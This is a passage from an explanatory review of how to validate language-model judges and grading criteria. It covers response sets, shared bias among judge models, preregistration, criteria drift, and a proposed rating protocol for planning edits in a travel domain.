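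Judge A sorts every edit into the correct one of the three groups, but rates the open cases reasonable when it must choose between reasonable and unreasonable. Judge B rates every open case clearly unreasonable and also wrongly rejects 10 of the clearly reasonable edits.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Matches the label that people picked | 70 | 90 |
| Matches the full set of labels that people consider defensible | 100 | 60 |
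| Accepts edits that people consider at least defensible (out of 70) | 70 | 30 |

The usual method selects Judge B, which rejects more than half of the edits that people would defend. Guerdan and colleagues propose letting raters mark every label they consider reasonable and comparing judges on these *response sets*. They tested nine commercial language models on 11 real rating tasks. The judges selected by the usual method performed up to 31 per cent worse than those selected using response sets.

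An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, proves that when a task has no label for "could be either", single picks don't determine the response sets, even if no rater makes a mistake. Many different mixtures of firm and divided opinions produce the same counts, so better statistics can't recover what the raters left out.

The earlier version also shows how much can depend on the missing information. It uses a public dataset of people's ratings of whether online comments were toxic, in which the labels don't distinguish "not toxic" from "hard to say". Nobody knows how many people who gave that combined label would also have accepted "toxic". If none would have, Claude Sonnet 3.5 makes the same decision as people on 61 per cent of comments and Mistral Small on 6 per cent. If 40 per cent would have, those figures become 42 per cent and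 100 per cent. Mistral Small probably called nearly every comment toxic, which is badly wrong only under the first assumption.

Another fix, which needs fewer ratings, is to add a third label, "maybe", and tell raters to use it whenever both of the other labels seem defensible. In the earlier version's simulations, one rating per item with this label was as useful for selecting a judge as three ratings without it. Raters' random mistakes mattered less than forced choices between two defensible labels, because random mistakes tend to lower every judge's score together and leave the ranking much the same.

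With response sets, someone has to decide what share of people must find an edit at least defensible before it goes in the acceptable set. For example, they have to decide whether 45 per cent is enough. The ratings don't determine this threshold, but they make the choice visible.

### References and written rules

An evaluator can also try to improve the judge by giving it a correct reference answer written by a person, as Krumdick and colleagues (2025) recommend in *No Free Labels*. They had people mark language models' answers as right or wrong, including answers to accounting and finance questions. Judges did much worse on questions they couldn't have answered themselves, even when their overall agreement with people looked high.

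This advice suits questions with one right answer. For a planning edit, a reference could lead the judge to reject a reasonable choice, such as a taxi, because the reference uses a bus. An evaluator could reduce that risk by supplying several references and stating that other answers may be just as good, but would need to test whether this changes the judge's ratings.

Judges don't always follow written instructions. In *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026), a language model sorted job advertisements by skill. Under the prompt's rules, a single mention of mentoring counted as evidence of communication skills only if the advertisement elaborated on it or gave other signs. The model applied such fine distinctions inconsistently, even after careful work on the prompt, and the paper recommends that people check borderline cases. Caglar and colleagues' rule about neighbouring cities is just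 as precise, but a short program can apply it without error. It makes sense to leave such rules to a program and use the judge only for what a program can't test.

Professional judgement can be harder still. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) used the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber and reports that a language model's grades differed substantially from the examining committee's. Training a judge on human ratings doesn't fully solve the problem, because the judge then inherits the raters' biases and inconsistencies, as *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out.

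### When language models agree with each other

In the methods of Caglar and colleagues, a language model estimates what is likely. If a language model also grades the result, the evaluation becomes circular. Suppose a language model ranks an express bus from A to C as the most reasonable fact to add, the search program returns that edit, and the same model then grades it as reasonable. The grade only repeats the ranking, so it is no evidence that a bus company or a passenger would agree.

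Two different language models can share a false impression of buses or kitchens, because they learned about them from much the same text. The model proposing an edit will then make a mistake that the model judging it will approve, and their agreement will look exactly like agreement between two well-informed people. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, a 2025 paper, also lists a more direct bias, the tendency of judges to favour their own outputs.

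The results in *STRIVE* contain what looks like an example. After a language model had written a set of four sentences, a judge could criticise it and ask for up to three revisions, and the process stopped early once the judge was satisfied. GPT-5.1 seems to have been the critic for the sets by the two commercial models, and Qwen3-30B was the critic for the sets by the four open models. The figures are the share of sets that passed every check:

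| Critic during revision | Judge of the result | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.1 | 28.3% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3-30B | 51.7% | 48.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-30B | 28.9% | 72.9% |

Each judge gave much higher grades after revision to the sets it had criticised itself, but Qwen3-30B's grades did not improve for the sets that GPT-5.1 had criticised. Qwen3-30B's average over all six models rose because of the four models whose sets it had criticised, and the paper calls those grades a self-evaluation. Baghel and colleagues still write that both judges agree that revision helps.

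GPT-5.1 may still be right, since it passed the comparison with human raters and Qwen3-30B didn't. But a set also had to pass the check on appearance, and neither judge had been validated on that. Blind human ratings of the sets from before and after revision would show which judge is right.

### Checking for shared bias

The most direct check is to have people judge a sample of the same edits. The formula for scoring against a fixed list applies to a judge as well. Let *a* be the share of edits that the judge accepts, *t* the share of reasonable edits that it accepts, and *f* the share of unreasonable ones. The true share of reasonable edits is then

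$$v = \frac{a - f}{t - f}$$

If the judge accepts 60 per cent of edits, and a human sample shows that *t* is .80 and *f* is .30, then *v* is .60. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds these two rates into its estimates instead of treating the judge's verdicts as true, and allows the rates to differ between kinds of output.

They need to differ, because shared bias raises *f* for some systems more than others. If the judge accepts 45 per cent of the unreasonable edits from a closely related language model, the same 60 per cent acceptance rate means only 43 per cent of that model's edits are reasonable. A human sample of another system's edits would not reveal this. The sample also has to be fairly large. If people find 50 unreasonable edits in it and the judge accepts 30 per cent of them, the margin of error on *f* is about .13, so *v* could be anywhere from .46 to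 .68.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if a judge is no more accurate than the system it grades, no method of correcting its verdicts can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. A study that would need people to label 400 edits without a judge would still need at least 200 labels with such a judge. In the paper's experiments, the savings were smaller than this limit.

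A cheaper check is to use judges from several developers. Mozafari and colleagues took a majority vote of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to decide whether answers matched a known correct one. If three judges are each wrong 20 per cent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is wrong about 10 per cent of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 20 per cent of the time, which is no better than a single judge. Someone looking only at the votes can't tell a shared mistake from a correct verdict, because the judges are unanimous in both cases. A second judge is therefore most useful when it disagrees with the first, as Qwen3-30B did with GPT-5.1.

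An evaluator can also plant unreasonable edits among the real ones and count how many the judge accepts. This gives a direct estimate of *f*, but only for the kind of edit planted. A judge that rejects "the kitchen is already tidy" every time may still accept subtler mistakes, just as the judges in *STRIVE* found the somewhat implausible sentences hardest. Planting subtler edits helps only if people agree that they are unreasonable, and people agree least about subtle edits. The evaluator should plant reasonable edits too, because a judge that rejected everything would get a perfect score on the unreasonable ones.

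It is safer to have a search program generate the planted edits and have people sort them first, because edits written by a language model will be unreasonable in ways that language models already recognise. Dietz, in *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?*, recommends more generally that people take the first step and the language model extend their work, because people who start from a model's verdicts may simply approve them.

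## Writing the criterion before seeing the outputs

It matters whether people decide which edits are reasonable before or after they see a language model's proposals, because most criteria leave room for interpretation. Suppose a model proposes an express bus in 40 of the 245 Travel problems. An evaluator who reads the answers first could accept these edits because real coaches skip towns, or reject them because services in these problems join only neighbouring cities. Either decision is defensible, and the choice changes the score by 16 percentage points.

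### Room to bend a standard

When a language model does the grading, evaluators have more room to adjust the standard after seeing the outputs. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, compared judges with different prompts, rating scales and language models. On a classification task, the judges were right 96.5 per cent of the time on average, and the design choices rarely affected this. But a detailed prompt lowered the judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching language models changed it by up to 56.1 points. An evaluator could therefore try several judges, keep the one that gives the results they want, and still truthfully report that it is accurate.

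Choices made after the grading can also change the results. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) re-examines its own results on how consistently language models describe the structure of a prompt. Merging the experimental runs by a different rule changed four of the eight rows in its ranking and moved its headline figure by 7.1 points.

### Preregistration

In *Preregistering NLP Research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) recommend that researchers in natural language processing (NLP) preregister their studies. This means recording their hypotheses, design and planned analysis in advance on a website that dates the entry, then following the plan and reporting any departures from it. Preregistration is increasingly common in medicine and psychology, but van Miltenburg and colleagues found only four papers in the ACL Anthology, NLP's main archive, that mentioned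 it.

Preregistration is useful even when nobody cheats. Researchers who choose their analysis as they go face what the statisticians Gelman and Loken call a garden of forking paths. Each choice looks like common sense given the data, but other data would have led to another choice. An evaluator who accepts express buses because the ones in the output look sensible is being honest, but might have written a stricter rule if the language model had proposed none.

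Van Miltenburg and colleagues list questions to answer before starting an error analysis, including how the researchers will sample the outputs, how many judges they will use, whether the judges are trained, how to check the judges' reliability, and whether the error categories are fixed. All of these apply to grading edits. Van Miltenburg and colleagues also favour *registered reports*, in which a journal reviews the plan and promises to publish the study whatever the results.

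They acknowledge that nobody can foresee every outcome and that a dishonest researcher could register a study after running it. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) develops the second problem in a dialogue. One speaker imagines Hippocrates examining ten soldiers with brain injuries, seeing which of his hypotheses fits, and registering only that one. This is easy to do in most language research, which uses existing datasets. If only plans made before data collection counted, each dataset could support just one preregistered study. The other speaker replies that this would encourage people to build new test sets. Building them is easier in planning than in most fields, because a program can generate new Travel problems whenever an evaluator needs them.

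### Testing on a language model that doesn't exist yet

Peeking is especially easy with language models, because anyone can run a released model repeatedly. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose registering the whole procedure and then running it on the first suitable language model released afterwards, so that the researcher can't have tuned the procedure to that model. They calculate that somebody who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited an average of 14.5 days for such a model.

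Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks where they knew the truth. In one, language models judged which of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, and presumably none were. In the other, the models compared what people had eaten on two consecutive days, and the second day was lower in calories about half the time. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings, and counted a result as false if it was at least 3 points above the truth. When they used the same combination on the next model released, the false result disappeared in 17 of 23 cases on the first task and 32 of 44 on the second.

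The second figure is less impressive than it looks. In the food task, 44 of the 184 usable results were false by this definition, so a result picked at random had a 76 per cent chance of being acceptable. The false results disappeared 73 per cent of the time, about what we would expect if most of them were luck. Only two of the 44 reached 59 per cent, Thomas and colleagues' threshold for statistical significance.

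Waiting for a new language model therefore protects well against lucky results and against a rule fitted to one model's answers. It doesn't help if the rule is too lenient, because a rule that accepts needless bus services will also accept them from the next model.

Other recent evaluations concentrate on making changes visible. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) asked language models to work out the laws of worlds with unfamiliar physics. Before running any of the models, Zhang put the predictions, prompts and pass criteria in a file and computed its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. Fixing a flaw discovered later requires a new version with its own hash, and results under that version must be labelled as departing from the original. Two model judges grade every answer, and the plan specifies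 that a person reviews their disagreements if they disagree on more than 25 per cent of a round. Nobody reviews the cases where the judges agree, so a mistake they share would go unnoticed.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, describes a more flexible plan. Its researchers changed their frozen rules once, after an independent review of the design but before computing any statistic that tested a hypothesis, and they list every later departure. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) goes further than either, because its plan also fixed which sentences the researchers could write under each possible outcome.

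### Criteria that change during grading

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) found that people often don't know their criterion before they use it, although everything above assumes that they do.

EvalGen is a tool for developers who need to check a language model's outputs automatically. GPT-4 suggests criteria, which the developer can edit, delete or add to. It then writes several candidate tests for each criterion, either as program code or as prompts for a model judge. Meanwhile, the developer marks outputs as good or bad. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the test that best matches those marks.

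Nine people who had built products with language models each tried the tool for up to 40 minutes. Their task had GPT-3.5-turbo name up to three well-known people or things mentioned in each of 100 tweets and describe each person or thing in a sentence, without extracting hashtags.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require this only of most names. Another participant noticed that some outputs contained "Nike" where the tweet had "#Nike", and had to reconsider what the rule about hashtags meant. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said. One participant gave bad marks to outputs that seemed fine, to be consistent with earlier marks.

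Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift* and conclude that people cannot fully determine the criteria before they judge outputs. They doubt that more time would have helped, and compare the process to a court, where standards are never fully settled because new cases keep arriving.

That conclusion is stronger than the study can support. Nine people worked briefly on one task, and most of them started from criteria that GPT-4 had suggested a few minutes earlier, so it isn't surprising that they changed their minds. The study doesn't test what happens when people spend a day writing a rule and trying to break it. Still, two participants found it very useful to grade some outputs before choosing criteria, and a third, who hadn't done so, said that everybody should have to look at 20 examples first.

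The participant who thought about "Nike" had found a gap in the rule. The two who relaxed "every name" to "most names" had lowered the standard to something closer to what the language model was doing, which preregistration is supposed to prevent. They may have been right to do so if the original rule was too strict, but someone who sees only the final criterion can't tell whether they were fixing the rule or accommodating the model's edits.

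An evaluator can allow both kinds of change if they are made on outputs that don't count towards the score. In a study described in *Evalet* (2025), participants revised a model judge's criteria after seeing its mistakes, and the researchers then tried the revised criteria on outputs they had generated separately. In *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?* (2026), by contrast, researchers revised their scoring instructions until a model judge agreed well with experts on 60 tasks, and they seem to have reported the agreement on those same 60. If so, the figure is probably too high. The judge and the experts agreed comparatively little on whether a different dataset or method was a reasonable substitute for the one in the reference, which is the part of the study most like judging a planning edit.

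### Seeing every edit in advance

The participants in the EvalGen study couldn't have looked at every possible output, because a language model can describe a tweet in endless ways. But when the edit is a fact added to a planning problem, an evaluator can look at the possible edits in advance. In the fourteen-city problem, 27 facts would each make the trip possible, and an evaluator who finds it hard to judge a fact without seeing it can look at all 27 before running any language model.

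Listing the kinds of fact an edit can add also exposes gaps in a rule. In this problem, an edit can add any of 191 bus services, 191 taxi services, 184 statements that one city neighbours another, and 13 extra positions for the traveller. It could therefore add a bus from A to C together with the statement that A and C are neighbours. A program that applied the rule about neighbouring cities to the edited file would accept this, so the rule has to refer to the neighbours listed in the original file.

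A bigger gap in the rule is that it permits needless services. The original file lists 12 pairs of neighbours, which allows 24 services in the listed directions. Ten of these already exist, so an edit can add any of the other 14. The trip becomes possible if the edit adds the bus or the taxi from B to C, and the other 12 services make no difference. The rule as written therefore accepts 12,288 edits to this problem, only two of which add nothing needless.

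Criteria drift is a much smaller problem for edits that add one fact than it was for descriptions of tweets. Some drift remains because a finite list of edits doesn't limit people's reasons for accepting them. Larger edits are also too numerous to inspect one by one. And if an edit can invent new objects, such as a spare key, the list is endless and the findings of Shankar and colleagues apply almost in full.

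### How often benchmarks define what they measure

Many benchmarks have a more basic problem than when the criterion was written. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how language model benchmarks define and measure things such as reasoning or harmlessness. They searched 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences up to 2024 and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. A team of 29 experts then answered a fixed set of questions about each paper.

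| Finding | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---:|
| The paper defines what the benchmark is meant to measure. | 78.2% |
| The paper gives evidence that the benchmark measures this. | 53.4% |
| Scoring uses exact matching with a reference, at least in part. | 81.3% |
| Scoring uses a model judge, at least in part. | 17.1% |
| Scoring uses human ratings, at least in part. | 13.0% |
| The paper uses statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. | 16.0% |

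The experts considered 47.8 per cent of the definitions contested, meaning that the term has many possible definitions or no clear one. "Reasonable" would surely belong in that group. The experts' judgements were only moderately reliable. On the 46 papers that had two reviewers, agreement corrected for chance averaged .524. The percentages that required interpretation, such as the share of contested definitions, are therefore approximate.

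Bean and colleagues recommend stating which definition a benchmark uses and, where people disagree, what doesn't count. They don't tell evaluators to avoid contested terms. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) requires authors to justify each benchmark and metric they use and discuss whether it measures what they care about. Caglar and colleagues stated most of their definitions but had no evidence that anyone else would accept them.

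### A protocol for the Travel domain

The following protocol combines evidence from studies of planning, grammar correction, code repair and rating. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and the amounts of time are rough guesses.

One step is to **name the use case and the judges**. The use case might assume that the description of the trip is accurate and that a regional transport authority can add services but can't move the traveller. The judges might be people who plan local transport or use it every week. Without this step, one rater may correct an outdated record while another proposes a new bus route. The drawbacks are that the score applies only to that use case and that transport planners are harder to recruit than students.

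The language model should receive the use case as well. In half of the runs, it should also receive the full rule, to separate failures to guess the rule from failures to apply it. This takes twice as many runs.

**Write the rule and its borderline cases.** An edit could count as reasonable if it adds only bus or taxi services between cities that the original file lists as neighbours, in either direction, and if the trip needs every one of them. The rule could make one exception, for a return service of the same kind on the same route. The evaluator then works through the cases most likely to cause arguments:

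| Edit | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A bus from B to C | Accept | It fills the only gap between neighbours on the way. |
| A bus from B to C and another back | Accept | Companies normally run services both ways. |
| A bus and a taxi from B to C | Reject | Either would be enough. |
| An express bus from A to C, which aren't neighbours | Reject, but expect raters to disagree | Every existing service joins neighbours, though real coaches often skip towns. |
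| A bus from A to C, with A and C declared neighbours | Reject | The edit changes the map to satisfy the rule. |
| The traveller starts in S instead of A | Reject | The authority can't move the traveller. |

For the fourteen-city problem, this rule accepts four edits instead of 12,288. Writing it takes perhaps a day and makes some arbitrary choices obvious. A critic can object to the verdict on express buses more easily now that it is explicit.

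**A second group lists edits independently.** Ten people who haven't seen the rule get the use case and 20 problems, and write down every edit they would accept. The planner discards the unsound ones. If 60 different edits remain and the rule accepts 42, the overlap is 70 per cent. If most of the other 18 involve express buses, the evaluator knows which part of the rule people dispute. This step would reveal a rule that only its authors find natural, and it gives an early estimate of coverage. At three minutes a problem, it takes ten hours of other people's time. The evaluator should use half of the problems to improve the rule and report the overlap on the other half, because the overlap will be too high on problems the rule was adjusted to fit.

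**The evaluator pilots the rule on separate problems, then freezes it.** The evaluator sets aside 45 of the 245 problems, runs some older language models on them, and revises the rule as often as necessary. Criteria drift can improve the rule at this stage without affecting any score that matters. With one answer per problem, a kind of edit that makes up 5 per cent of a language model's answers has a 90 per cent chance of appearing in the pilot, but one that makes up 1 per cent has only a 36 per cent chance, so some surprises will remain. Setting aside the 45 problems raises the margin of error only slightly, from 6.3 to 6.9 points for a score near 50 per cent.

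Freezing means publishing the rule, the program that applies it, the prompts and the planned analysis with a date and a hash. If the evaluator later finds a mistake, the corrected rule becomes a second version, and the paper reports the scores under both. Where the schedule allows, the main test should use a language model released after the freeze date. The evaluator should also save every output, because language models can become unavailable. Four of the eight services studied in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* had closed within ten weeks.

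**Raters who don't know where the edits came from can identify good edits that the rule wrongly rejects.** In the original unsolvability experiment, GPT-4 working alone produced 164 sound edits in Travel, and 98 of them broke the rule. It is better to send raters all 164 in random order than only the 98, so that they can't assume every edit has already failed. Their ratings also show whether the rule accepts edits that it shouldn't. Five raters spending a minute on each edit would need about 14 hours in total for each language model. The evaluator has to decide beforehand how many of the five must approve an edit, for example four.

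Raters' standards can also shift, especially if they work in several batches. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) studied research ideas that people rated in two waves. One control idea appeared in both, and the paper used the change in its rating to estimate how far the raters' standards had moved. A correction based on a single item is unreliable, so an evaluator of Travel edits might repeat ten of them in every batch, which would add less than an hour of rating each time.

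**An evaluator should report both the score under the frozen rule and the score after the ratings.** GPT-4 found a sound and reasonable edit for 66 of the 245 problems, or 27 per cent. If raters approved 30 of the 98 edits that broke the rule, and rejected none that satisfied it, the score after the ratings would be 39 per cent. If another language model scored 30 per cent under the rule and 33 per cent after the ratings, the ranking would reverse, and a reader could see that it depends on edits that break the rule but that raters approve, such as express buses. The score under the rule is easy to reproduce, because anybody can run the rule on a new language model for almost nothing. The score after the ratings is closer to what people think, but every new language model needs another round of raters. The frozen plan should specify which score goes in the abstract, because an evaluator who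 chooses afterwards can pick the one that favours their preferred system.
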